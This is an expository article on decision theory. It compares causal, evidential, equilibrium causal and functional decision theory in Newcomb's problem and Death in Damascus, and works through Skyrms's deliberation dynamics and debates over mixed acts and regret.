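# Equilibrium causal decision theory and functional decision theory in problems with a predictor

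## Predictor problems and the standard theories they test

A predictor problem is a decision in which someone has already acted on a forecast of what the agent will choose. The agent knows about the forecast and trusts it, but she cannot change what the forecaster did. The two most discussed examples are Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, the forecaster may or may not have put a million dollars in a box. In Death in Damascus, the forecaster is Death, who has already picked the city where he will look for his victim.

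Philosophers use these stories to test theories of rational choice. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act she would most like to learn she was about to perform. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever her act cannot influence. Usually the two agents do the same thing, because an act is normally good news only when it causes something good. In problems with a predictor, however, an act can be good news because it is evidence of a favorable prediction, even though it does not cause that prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish it from EDT. But its verdict in Death in Damascus keeps reversing, and critics think that following it leads to worse outcomes in both problems.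 Equilibrium causal decision theory and functional decision theory are two attempts to do better.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The figures below are from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she predicted one-boxing, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone away.

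| | Forecast: box B only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Many people find the answer obvious, but they disagree about which answer is right. Some people think the case for one-boxing is settled by the fact that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers point to the columns of the table, which show that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. An act is dominated when some alternative does better in every state of the world that the agent cannot influence. The agent can no longer influence the contents of box B, so one-boxing is a dominated act.

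The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the point with an imaginary friend who helped fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend signals "take both" whether box B is empty or full. An agent who would trust that signal already knows what it will be, so she could follow the advice without such a friend.

### Two ways of supposing an act

Dominance arguments can be badly mistaken. Suppose a student reasons that studying for her exam is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying changes their probability. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical example in which passing is 90% likely if she studies and 20% likely if she does not. The outcomes are worth 1 (study and pass), −8 (study and fail), 5 (pass without studying) and −2 (fail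 without studying). If we weight each outcome by its probability given the act, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying is worth −0.6.

So the weight on a state has to vary with the act. EDT and CDT part over what kind of variation counts. Write P for the agent's degrees of belief and u(a, s) for the value of the outcome when she performs act a in state s. The evidential value of an act is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

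where the sum runs over the states and P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(s and a) divided by P(a). To find it, the agent adds "I do a" to her stock of beliefs and sees how likely s then looks. In Newcomb's problem, if she values money in proportion to its amount and expects the predictor to be right 99% of the time whichever act she performs, the sums are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
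- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The EDT agent therefore prefers taking one box by a wide margin. With these payoffs, she would still take one box if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

David Lewis, in a 1981 paper that argued for a causal theory, complained that the evidential theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters over which the agent has no control. One consequence, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, illustrates this. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal what is in box B unless the agent pays $100,000. An EDT agent who has seen inside will take both boxes whatever she sees, because only the extra $1,000 is then at stake. But her taking both boxes is strong evidence that box B is empty, so she values looking at about $11,000, compared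 with about $890,000 for paying to stay ignorant and then one-boxing. She therefore pays, although the money in the box is the same either way.

CDT replaces the conditional probability with a causal one:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate P(s | do(a)), the agent imagines intervening to set her act to a. She updates the probabilities of the act's effects and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on the act, by contrast, also changes her beliefs about its causes, including the traits and motives from which a predictor could have foreseen it.

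Ordinary language marks the same contrast. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Nazi Germany obtaining nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who supposes that it *did* obtain them still accepts that Hitler never used any, and infers that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped him. Someone who supposes that it *had* obtained them reasons forward from 1944 and expects that he would have used them. EDT relies on the first kind of supposition, called indicative, and CDT on the second, called subjunctive.

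In Newcomb's problem the forecast lies upstream of the choice. Let p be the agent's degree of belief that box B is full. Since neither act would alter the contents, P(full | do(one-box)) and P(full | do(two-box)) both equal p, and the causal values come to:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 whatever p is. The dominance argument is thus a special case of maximising causal expected utility.

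An equivalent way of writing CDT, due to Lewis, will matter for what follows. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how outcomes would depend on each available act. Newcomb's problem has two that matter. On one of them, taking box B would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. On the other, the same acts would yield nothing and $1,000. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, and nothing she does can make one of them true rather than the other, so she weights each by how likely she now thinks it:

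U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other formulations of CDT, which make the same recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions, and they agree on the two problems here. The important feature of Lewis's version is that P(K) is not conditional on the act. It is the agent's current opinion about how the world is arranged, and in a predictor problem that opinion can change with her opinion about herself.

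### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, brought the second problem into decision theory. They adapted a story that Somerset Maugham used in a 1933 play. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that the story goes back at least to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting for him. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book drawn up weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies only if the book names the city he is in.

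The original problem is symmetrical between the cities. Armendt credits Reed Richter (1984) with asymmetrical versions, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses one. The agent values her life at $1,000. Staying in Damascus is free and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Death chose his city yesterday by perfectly predicting hers, and he cannot change it. She knows all this.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
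|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

An EDT agent stays in Damascus. Given that she stays, she is certain to die there, for a value of 0. Given that she flees, she is certain to die in Aleppo, for a value of −1, because the trip costs a dollar. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, reaches the same verdict with slightly different payoffs and observes that EDT is indifferent between the cities when travel is free.

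The CDT agent has to start from her beliefs about where Death already is. Those beliefs depend on her act probabilities, that is, her own degrees of belief that she will perform each act. Say she is 90% sure that she will stay. Because Death predicts perfectly, she is also 90% sure that he is in Damascus. Her choice cannot move him, so she applies the same 90% to both acts:

- staying: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100
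- fleeing: 0.9 × 999 + 0.1 × (−1) = 899

Fleeing looks far better at first, but concluding that CDT recommends it would be hasty. The agent can see that fleeing looks better and believes she does what looks better, so she now expects to flee. She should therefore also expect Death to be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better than fleeing.

| Agent's probability of staying | Causal value of staying | Causal value of fleeing |
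|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 999 |
| 90% | 100 | 899 |
| 50% | 500 | 499 |
| 10% | 900 | 99 |
| 0% | 1,000 | −1 |

Each act looks good only while she thinks she is unlikely to do it. Levinstein and Soares point out that she cannot escape this problem by making up her mind. If she is certain that she will go to Aleppo, then either she stays in Damascus and her certainty was mistaken, or she goes even though she expects that staying would cause a better outcome.

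Newcomb's problem does not have this instability. As the agent grows more confident that she will take both boxes, she grows more confident that box B is empty, but taking both still looks better by $1,000. The objection to CDT in Newcomb's problem is that following it costs the agent money, whereas in Death in Damascus the first difficulty is determining what CDT recommends.

One way out would be to deny that the agent has probabilities for her own acts. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so a person who is still deciding has no degrees of belief about what she will do. The philosopher James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may legitimately have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports the exchange, sides with Joyce and suggests that the difficulty lies in measuring such beliefs by bets, because a bet on one's own act may change the act. Even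 if Levi were right, the problem would probably remain. The agent still needs some opinion about which city Death is in, and since she knows that his prediction is perfect, she can hardly have that opinion without also having one about what she will do.

### Ratifiable and mixed acts

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, introduced a test called ratifiability, which both options in Damascus fail. In the causal version of the test, an act is ratifiable if it still has maximal causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable. In Damascus, if the agent has decided to stay, staying is worth 0 and fleeing 999, so staying is not ratifiable. If she has decided to flee, fleeing is worth −1 and staying 1,000, so fleeing is not ratifiable either. She has no other options, so a rule to choose only ratifiable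 acts excludes everything she could do.

Failing this test is different from being dominated. Staying beats fleeing if Death is in Aleppo and loses to it if he is in Damascus, so neither act dominates the other. If the story also let the agent buy the $1 passage to Aleppo and not use it, that act would be dominated by staying without buying it. It would be worth −1 if Death is in Damascus and 999 if he is in Aleppo, a dollar less in each case. The agent could rule it out without any view about where Death is, but she can't rule out staying or fleeing that way.

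A ratifiable option may appear if she can perform a mixed act, which means letting a random device with chosen odds decide which city she goes to. Armendt notes that an even mixture of the two acts is ratifiable in the symmetrical problem. If she supposes that she has decided to toss a fair coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so no option is better than the coin. With the $1 fare, the fair coin is not ratifiable. On the same supposition, staying is worth 500, fleeing 499 and the coin 499.50, so she would rather stay. The odds have to favour Damascus slightly, so that Death is slightly more likely to be there and the extra danger offsets the saved fare.

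Whether this helps her depends on what Death can foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the mixed act self-ratifying, assuming that Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Levinstein and Soares assume that he can because, they argue, a Death who could be baffled by a mental coin toss would no longer be the perfect predictor of the original story. Their agent cannot see any pattern in her coin beyond its overall odds, but Death can, and he is waiting for her every time. Paul Weirich (1985) imagined a Death who knows if the man randomises and punishes him for it by hunting him down wherever he is.

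### What a remedy would have to supply

Any repair of CDT has to give a verdict in Death in Damascus that still holds once the agent is aware of it. The man in the story must do something, and a theory does not guide him if it makes each option wrong as soon as he settles on it. Richter and others took this as a reason to reject CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes only that the theory needs to be extended to unstable cases. That seems fair as far as instability goes, because the formula for U(a) does not specify which of the agent's successive beliefs to use.

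The other charge is that causal reasoners suffer losses they can foresee. An agent who flees to Aleppo spends a dollar and dies there, having known that she would die wherever she went. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* illustrates the loss with a side bet. Suppose an agent thought she was only 0.01% likely to travel to Aleppo. When she hears Death's warning, she is 99.99% confident that Damascus is the city where she would die, so she gives herself a 99.99% chance of surviving in Aleppo. As part of the same decision, she is offered a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she lives. She buys it and flees. The ticket is worthless, because the terms of the problem give her no chance of surviving. Once she notices that she is fleeing, she realises this and will sell the ticket back for a cent, leaving the seller 99 cents ahead.

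This charge still applies when the agent reaches a stable verdict. An agent who settles on even odds between the cities still puts her chance of survival at one half, values the ticket at $5.50, and buys it. A defender of CDT must therefore either change what the agent believes when she chooses or explain why such a loss does not count against her.

Equilibrium causal decision theory, which Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) built on work by Skyrms, keeps the causal formula but has the agent apply it only after her beliefs about her own choice and its likely effects have stopped changing. In functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares proposed, the agent takes herself to be choosing the output of her decision procedure. She selects the output that would have the best results, and counts the predictor's forecast among the things that depend on it.

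## Equilibrium causal decision theory: deliberating until beliefs settle

In Death in Damascus, CDT's ranking of the two cities reverses whenever the agent changes her mind about where she will go, so she needs a way to decide which ranking to act on. Joyce (2012) proposes one in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, a reply to several alleged counterexamples to CDT that Andy Egan published in 2007, including one about a would-be assassin with a brain lesion.

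### Evaluating an act and acting on the evaluation

Egan took CDT to require that an agent always perform the act that ranks highest given her current beliefs. Joyce thinks this conflates two things that CDT distinguishes, and he states a separate principle for each.

According to Current Evaluation, an agent should, at any time t, value each of her options by its causal expected utility, calculated with the beliefs she holds at t. This principle alone does not determine what she should do.

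Under Full Information, she may act on those values only if they are based on beliefs that take into account all the evidence that is freely available to her at t and relevant to what her acts are likely to cause.

Joyce explains the difference with a hand of blackjack. A player has seen the dealer's eight and one of her own cards, a seven. She hasn't looked at her other card, but she can do so without penalty. She knows that she should stand if her cards total 17 or more and take another card if they total 16 or less. She works out that she has a 0.4 chance of holding at least 17, so taking a card has the higher expected payoff. She has evaluated her options correctly given her present beliefs, but she would be foolish to act on that evaluation when she could look at the card first.

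The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence of this sort is never worth refusing. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. Let e range over the possible results of looking, and let U(a | e) be the value of act a once the agent has learned e. Then:

- choosing now is worth max over a of Σₑ P(e) · U(a | e)
- looking first is worth Σₑ P(e) · (max over a of U(a | e))

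An agent who chooses now must pick one act for every possible result, while one who looks first can pick the best act for each. So looking first is never worth less, and it is worth more if there is any chance that the result will change her decision. If the blackjack player scores 1 for the right move and 0 for the wrong one, taking a card blind is worth 0.6 and looking first is worth 1. The theorem assumes that looking does not change the world and that the agent will respond sensibly to what she sees. It fails for EDT, which is why the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem would pay to keep box B shut.

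### What an agent learns from her own evaluation

In Death in Damascus, the agent is at first 90% sure that she will stay, and she calculates that fleeing is worth 899 and staying 100. The result of this calculation is itself evidence about where Death is, but she has not yet used it.

If she considers herself free to go to either city, noticing that fleeing looks better should make her more confident that she will flee, and so that Death is in Aleppo. CDT's verdict reverses because of this link between what she expects to do and where she expects Death to be. (Her opening state of mind was odd in any case, since she ranked fleeing far above staying but gave herself only a 10% chance of fleeing.) The comparison is therefore directly relevant to what her acts would cause, and she loses nothing by taking it into account. Under Full Information, she may not flee on the basis of that comparison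 until she has done so.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) describes deliberation as a feedback loop. The agent's act probabilities are evidence about the state of the world, her beliefs about the state determine her expected utilities, and her expected utilities are evidence about what she will do.

The loop arises only if her act is correlated with the state. If Death had chosen his city by tossing a fair coin, her inclinations would be no evidence of where he was. Staying would be worth 500 and fleeing 499 however confident she was of doing either, so she could act on her first evaluation. Joyce makes the same point about a version of Egan's case in which the agent's preferences are no evidence about her lesion. Under CDT, she should then act on her initial beliefs, and Joyce thinks this is right.

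One might object that a calculation cannot teach a perfectly rational agent anything, because the values of her acts already follow from her beliefs and desires. Joyce accepts the premise but replies that a perfectly rational agent who considers herself free would never be 90% sure of staying while ranking fleeing higher, so her beliefs would have been settled from the start. A less than perfect reasoner reaches the same settled beliefs by deliberating. In his lecture slides *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) calls talk of deliberation "a crutch" and adds that equilibrium is what matters.

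This reply also helps with a gap in the appeal to Good's theorem, which in its simplest form is about observing something, such as a card. Skyrms shows that the theorem also covers learning by thinking alone, provided that the agent's current opinion equals the average of the opinions she expects she might end up with. An agent who has not yet done the calculation may meet this condition. If she can already foresee that the calculation will move her from 90% to about 50%, she does not meet it, but then she has no reason to wait for the calculation before changing her mind.

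The 2009 slides add a condition called Belief in Rationality. An agent may act on her current values only if they are consistent with her being highly confident that she will do what maximises expected utility. At 90% she fails this test as well. Fleeing has the higher expected utility only when she thinks it more likely than not that she will stay, so she can't also be highly confident that she will flee.

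### Whether this amends causal decision theory

Frank Arntzenius and some other theorists who agree that a choice should rest on settled beliefs treat this requirement as an addition to CDT. Joyce writes that "the deliberational perspective is thus already part of CDT." As he understands it, CDT requires an agent to rely on her best information about what her acts would cause and to ignore what they merely indicate about things she cannot influence. Information about her own inclinations can be relevant to what her acts would cause. In the Damascus case it is, because it bears on how likely she is to survive in each city.

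Joyce blames a historical accident for the fact that so many people, Egan included, took CDT to work from initial beliefs alone. CDT's founders developed the theory in response to Nozick's article on Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever the agent believes about box B. Since it made no difference which beliefs she used, causal theorists began writing as though only her initial ones mattered. Joyce cites Lewis's 1981 paper as an example. This habit caused no problems until they turned to decisions without a dominant act.

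Equilibrium CDT and EDT both let an agent use evidence about her own choice, but they use it differently. An evidential agent evaluates staying as if Death were certainly in Damascus, and fleeing as if he were certainly in Aleppo. If she is undecided, she believes neither. The causal agent uses her expectations about her own choice to form a single opinion about where Death is, then evaluates both acts using that opinion.

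Joyce argues more convincingly that agents should follow Full Information than that the principle was part of CDT all along. The formula for U(a) doesn't include it, and a duty to use free evidence looks like a general rule of sensible choice that an evidential theorist could also adopt. Causal theorists also disagree about how strict the duty is. Huttegger observes that on Armendt's version of CDT, a rational agent may stop deliberating early if costs or other constraints force her to. The practical difference is probably small, because Full Information covers only free evidence. But whether the principle is part of CDT affects which criticisms of the theory are fair. If Joyce is right, an argument that CDT tells the agent to flee at 90%, and then to stay once she expects to flee, misapplies the theory both times.

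### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Full Information sets a condition for acting, and an agent also needs a way to reach it. Brian Skyrms had already described one in a 1982 paper, which, as Armendt notes, includes a problem about a "mean demon" with the same form as Death in Damascus. Skyrms developed the model in a 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. An agent in the model begins with a probability for each of her acts and then goes through these steps:

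1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her current beliefs about the state of the world.
2. She calculates the value of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by her act probabilities: U(SQ) = Σₐ P(a) · U(a).
3. She shifts probability towards the acts that are better than the status quo.
4. She adjusts her beliefs about the state of the world to fit her new act probabilities, and returns to the first step.

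The agent values the status quo as much as a mixed act with the same odds. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives the two conditions that Skyrms places on the third step. The agent may raise the probability of an act only if it is better than the status quo, and she must raise the total probability of all the acts that are better. A rule that meets both conditions "seeks the good". Joyce adds that the rule should not cut an act's probability to zero merely because the act is currently below average, since it may look better later.

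A deliberational equilibrium is a state that further rounds of deliberation leave unchanged. Harper reports Skyrms's proof that all rules that seek the good have the same equilibria. The choice among these rules therefore affects the path of the agent's deliberation but not the states in which it could end.

In *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Pacuit reports Skyrms's argument for continuing to deliberate instead of simply performing the act that now looks best. If she thinks that further deliberation has any chance of giving her information that changes her decision, it would be incoherent for her to stop. This is Good's theorem again, with the calculation in place of the card, and it holds only if she loses nothing by deliberating.

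The rule that Joyce uses as his example is the Bayesian one:

new P(a) = P(a) · U(a) / U(SQ)

To apply the rule, the agent first adds a constant to all the utilities so that the worst possible outcome is worth zero. This leaves the differences between acts unchanged and prevents negative probabilities. With two acts, the rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their utilities, just as Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods. Harper calls it the Darwin rule because Skyrms took it from models of evolution in which strategies spread in proportion to their success.

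### The equilibrium in Damascus

Let p be the agent's probability of staying. Death predicts perfectly, so p is also her probability that he is in Damascus. The values of her acts are:

- staying: 1,000(1 − p)
- fleeing: 999p − (1 − p) = 1,000p − 1

The worst outcome, dying in Aleppo after paying the fare, is worth −1, so she adds 1 to every value before applying the rule. At p = 0.9, staying is then worth 101 and fleeing 900. The status quo is worth 0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × 900 = 180.9, and her new probability of staying is 0.9 × 101 / 180.9, or about 0.5025. After this one round, she thinks Death is almost equally likely to be in either city, and fleeing has only a slight advantage. The table gives the values without the added 1.

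| Round | Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 100 | 899 |
| 1 | 0.50249 | 497.51 | 501.49 |
| 2 | 0.500502 | 499.498 | 499.502 |
| Limit | 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

She can find the limit without going through the rounds. As long as one act is better than the other, a rule that seeks the good will move probability towards it. If she still gives both acts some probability when she comes to rest, they must be worth the same:

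1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1

This gives 2,000p = 1,001, so p = 0.5005. At equilibrium she is 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% that she will flee. The 0.05 percentage points above one half offset the fare. Armendt notes that the equilibrium is exactly one half in the symmetrical version of the problem.

The equation directly fixes only how likely she thinks Death is to be in Damascus, and her confidence that she will stay follows from that. If Death's forecasts were right only 99% of the time, the two acts would still be worth the same only when she thought him 50.05% likely to be in Damascus, which would require her to be about 50.051% confident of staying. This equilibrium disappears if he is very unreliable. With an accuracy of 50.02%, even an agent who was certain of staying would think him only 50.02% likely to be in Damascus, which is too little to make fleeing worth a dollar.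 Staying would then be better whatever she expected to do, and deliberation would end with her certain of staying.

The agent's initial probabilities hardly matter in this problem. With the Bayesian rule, an agent who begins 99.99% sure of staying falls to about 92% after one round and to about 50.3% after two. The exception is an agent who starts out certain that she will stay. The rule multiplies probabilities, so the probability of fleeing stays at zero however attractive fleeing looks. Huttegger mentions this as a general feature of the rule. In this case the rule does not seek the good, because fleeing is better than the status quo but its probability does not rise. Her certainty is therefore an artefact of the formula and not a genuine deliberational equilibrium.

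In other problems, the result can depend heavily on the starting beliefs. Harper discusses a game in which a player may take a safe payoff of 0.6 or choose between two riskier acts, one of which would pay 1 if the other player responded as Harper thinks a rational player would. If both players begin by assigning equal probabilities to all their own acts, the Bayesian rule leads the first player to the safe payoff. Harper argues that this is the wrong solution and that the theory needs some account of which starting beliefs are reasonable. This difficulty does not arise in Death in Damascus because it has only one equilibrium.

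The agent's route there need not be so direct. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator of Skyrms's model, uses a different rule, named after the game theorist John Nash. In its simplest form, the agent adds to each act's probability the amount by which the act's expected utility exceeds that of the status quo, if it does, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Applied to the dollar values above, the Nash rule takes her from 90% sure of staying to 99.9% sure of fleeing, then to 99.9% sure of staying, and so on without end. If she counts utility in thousands of dollars, which makes each adjustment much smaller, the same rule takes her smoothly from 0.9 to 0.524, 0.511 and 0.506, and on towards 0.5005. Armendt notes that deliberation in discrete steps may oscillate, but that convergence is guaranteed if the adjustments shrink in a suitable way. An agent who swings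 endlessly between the cities does so because she adjusts too much after each calculation, not because the equilibrium is flawed.

Once she reaches equilibrium, learning the values of her acts gives her no reason to change her mind. Both acts are worth 499.5, so their values favour neither city and give her no evidence about which one she will choose or which one Death foresaw. She has satisfied Full Information, and the reversals have stopped. But CDT now ranks the two acts equally, and Joyce and Arntzenius disagree about whether she may simply pick one.

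### Why deliberation leaves two-boxing untouched

The same procedure applies to Newcomb's problem. Let p now be the agent's probability of taking both boxes, and suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice she makes. Her probability that box B is full is then 0.99(1 − p) + 0.01p, or 0.99 − 0.98p. This falls as she becomes more confident of taking both boxes, so there is feedback here too. The values of her acts change as follows:

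| Probability of taking both boxes | Value of taking box B only | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 90% | 108,000 | 109,000 |
| 99% | 19,800 | 20,800 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Both values fall steeply, but the gap between them stays at $1,000. Unlike in Damascus, the two values can therefore never be equal, so no equilibrium leaves her undecided. If she starts by giving two-boxing some chance, a rule that seeks the good keeps raising its probability until she is certain that she will two-box.

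With the Bayesian rule this takes a long time. From a 50% start, the first round takes her only to about 50.05%, because $1,000 is a small fraction of half a million, and she needs roughly 700 rounds to reach 99%. Harper's complaint about a different example applies here. The agent was supposed to deliberate further because new information might change her decision, so a sensible agent should be able to take a short cut when it cannot. The Newcomb agent keeps learning about box B, but she can see before she starts that nothing she learns could reverse her ranking. Joyce reaches the same conclusion about an altered version of Egan's case in which one act dominates. An agent may act on her initial beliefs there because it makes no difference which beliefs she uses.

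The calculation assumes that she still trusts the predictor equally whichever act she considers. The 2009 slides describe another way of updating, in which the agent instead keeps fixed how likely she is to perform each act given the state of the world. If she did this in Newcomb's problem, and thought that people whom the predictor expects to take both boxes do so 99% of the time, she could never become more than 99% sure of taking both. She would know that it was her best option and still expect that she might not do it. Joyce argues of a similar case that nobody who believes herself free to choose could accept this. She would rank the two acts the same way under either method.

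Repeated revision does not in itself favour two-boxing. An evidential agent can also deliberate in rounds. If she holds the predictor's reliability fixed, one-boxing is worth 990,000 to her and two-boxing 11,000 at every stage, so the Bayesian rule multiplies the odds in favour of one-boxing by 90 each time. A single round takes her from 50% to about 99% sure that she will take only box B. Huttegger confirms that evidential deliberation almost always ends in one-boxing on this assumption, whereas the corresponding causal models end in two-boxing. The disagreement therefore comes from the formula each agent applies in each round, and more deliberation will not remove it.

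Equilibrium CDT thus answers the complaint that CDT's assessment of Death in Damascus never stops changing, but it gives a one-boxer no new reason to accept CDT. If anything, deliberation makes the cost of two-boxing clearer to the agent. She may start out valuing that choice at $501,000. By the end she still takes both boxes, but she is 99% sure that box B is empty and values her choice at $11,000, the same value it has under EDT.

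## What to do once deliberation has settled

At equilibrium, the agent in Death in Damascus is 50.05% confident that she will stay, and each city is worth 499.5 to her. Equilibrium theorists agree that she should have these beliefs but disagree about what she should then do, because CDT's formula now ranks staying and fleeing equally.

### A rule against foreseeable regret

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that anyone who can tell in advance that she will regret a decision is not fully rational. He names it after Edith Piaf, the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien", and uses it against EDT and then, in a different way, against CDT.

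His argument against EDT relies on a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. Write D₁(a) for how desirable an act is to the agent now and D₂(a) for how desirable it will be to her later. If all that will happen in between is that she updates her beliefs on new evidence, then

D₁(a) = E₁[D₂(a)]

where E₁ is the expectation given her present beliefs. Arntzenius supports this with an imaginary friend who shares her initial beliefs and values, learns something she does not know, and may only advise her. She should take his advice, and her better informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

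EDT violates the principle in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent values one-boxing more now, but she knows that she will value two-boxing more once she has seen inside box B. CDT satisfies the principle because it weights outcomes by unconditional probabilities, and an agent's present expectation of her future unconditional probability equals her present one. This does not hold for the conditional probabilities that EDT uses.

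CDT satisfies the principle in Damascus too. At equilibrium, the agent gives herself a 50.05% chance of learning that she will stay, which would make fleeing worth 999. She gives herself a 49.95% chance of learning that she will flee, which would make fleeing worth −1. The average is 499.5, which is what fleeing is worth to her now. But she can still foresee that she will regret whichever act she settles on, before she has carried it out. Arntzenius therefore appeals directly to Piaf's maxim when he argues that decision instability is a problem for CDT.

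His remedy is to allow mixed decisions, in an unusual sense. On his tentative view, to make a mixed decision is just to have certain degrees of belief in one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. It does not involve randomizing. He notes that people do not have a chance device in their heads, and that an agent who had one would face a different problem, with infinitely many acts to choose from, one for each probability she could set. He admits that the result is odd, because decision theory now evaluates the agent's beliefs about what she will do and no longer determines which acts are rational.

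An agent can always meet this demand if there are finitely many acts and states and her rule for revising beliefs is continuous, because Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one equilibrium. Continuity excludes some imaginable predictors, such as one who pays her only if she ends up uncertain what she will do. *No Regrets* argues in a note that no such predictor could exist if the laws of nature are continuous.

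### Picking, tossing a coin, or acting sooner

Joyce concludes that once the agent's beliefs take in all the free evidence, maximising causal expected utility is both necessary and sufficient for acting rationally. The two cities tie, so the agent may go to either or, Joyce thinks, let a coin decide. Foreseeable regret does not count against any of these choices, because the expected utilities already include it. The value of fleeing, 499.5, combines a 50.05% chance of 999 with a 49.95% chance of −1, and the second outcome is the one she would regret. Marking fleeing down again for possible regret would count that outcome twice.

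William Harper argued in a 1986 article that she should choose a ratifiable act, and that a mixed act can supply one when no pure act will do. With the $1 fare, the coin has to favour Damascus by 50.05 to 49.95. One objection is that, on the usual way of valuing mixed acts, tossing this coin is worth 499.5, the same as going to either city, so expected utility gives her no reason to toss it. Harper needs a separate principle that no alternative should look better once she has made her choice. That seems a reasonable way to break a tie, since by her own estimate she loses nothing by it. But against Paul Weirich's Death, who hunts down anyone who randomises, there may be no ratifiable act at all. Armendt adds that we should be careful about solving a decision problem by giving the agent options that the problem did not contain.

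Armendt defends what he calls unadorned CDT, which does not require equilibrium. On this theory, the agent should at any moment choose whichever act is best given her beliefs at that moment. If she has to act while she is still 90% sure of staying, she should flee. If she has time to think further, the recommendation may change, but Armendt regards this as an update and not a retraction, as when an adviser revises her advice because new reports have come in. Foreseeable regret does not trouble him either, since no pure act in an unstable problem is immune to it.

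He thinks that this differs little in practice from what Arntzenius and Joyce recommend, because an alert agent with unlimited time will reach equilibrium anyway. He doubts that people could calculate the equilibrium in problems with irregular payoffs, but they can often see after a step or two that deliberation will end in a tie. He therefore recommends that they "just pick", a shortcut that all three accounts can accept.

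If the agent notices herself picking an act, she may gain a reason to reverse her choice. Suppose she picks Aleppo and sets off for the city gate, and her confidence that she will stay drops to 40%. Staying is now worth 600 to her and fleeing 399, so she has reason to turn back. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) sees two ways for her to reach Aleppo. Her beliefs might remain at equilibrium until it is too late to change course, which he finds implausible, or she might continue even though she now thinks staying is better, which he finds uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would seem to avoid this problem, because deciding to toss it does not change her beliefs about whether she will stay.

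### What a mixed act is worth

Plommer mainly objects that Arntzenius, Joyce and others miscalculate the value of the coin by averaging the values of the pure acts, weighted by the coin's odds. He explains the mistake with a bet about pets. You have adopted two brothers, Tom and Tim, and a fair coin has determined whether both are cats or both are dogs. A $100 bet on Tim's species is fair whichever side you take. Your friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are then certain to lose, because Tom's species determines your bet and Tim's species always matches it. The average of the two bets' values doesn't reflect this.

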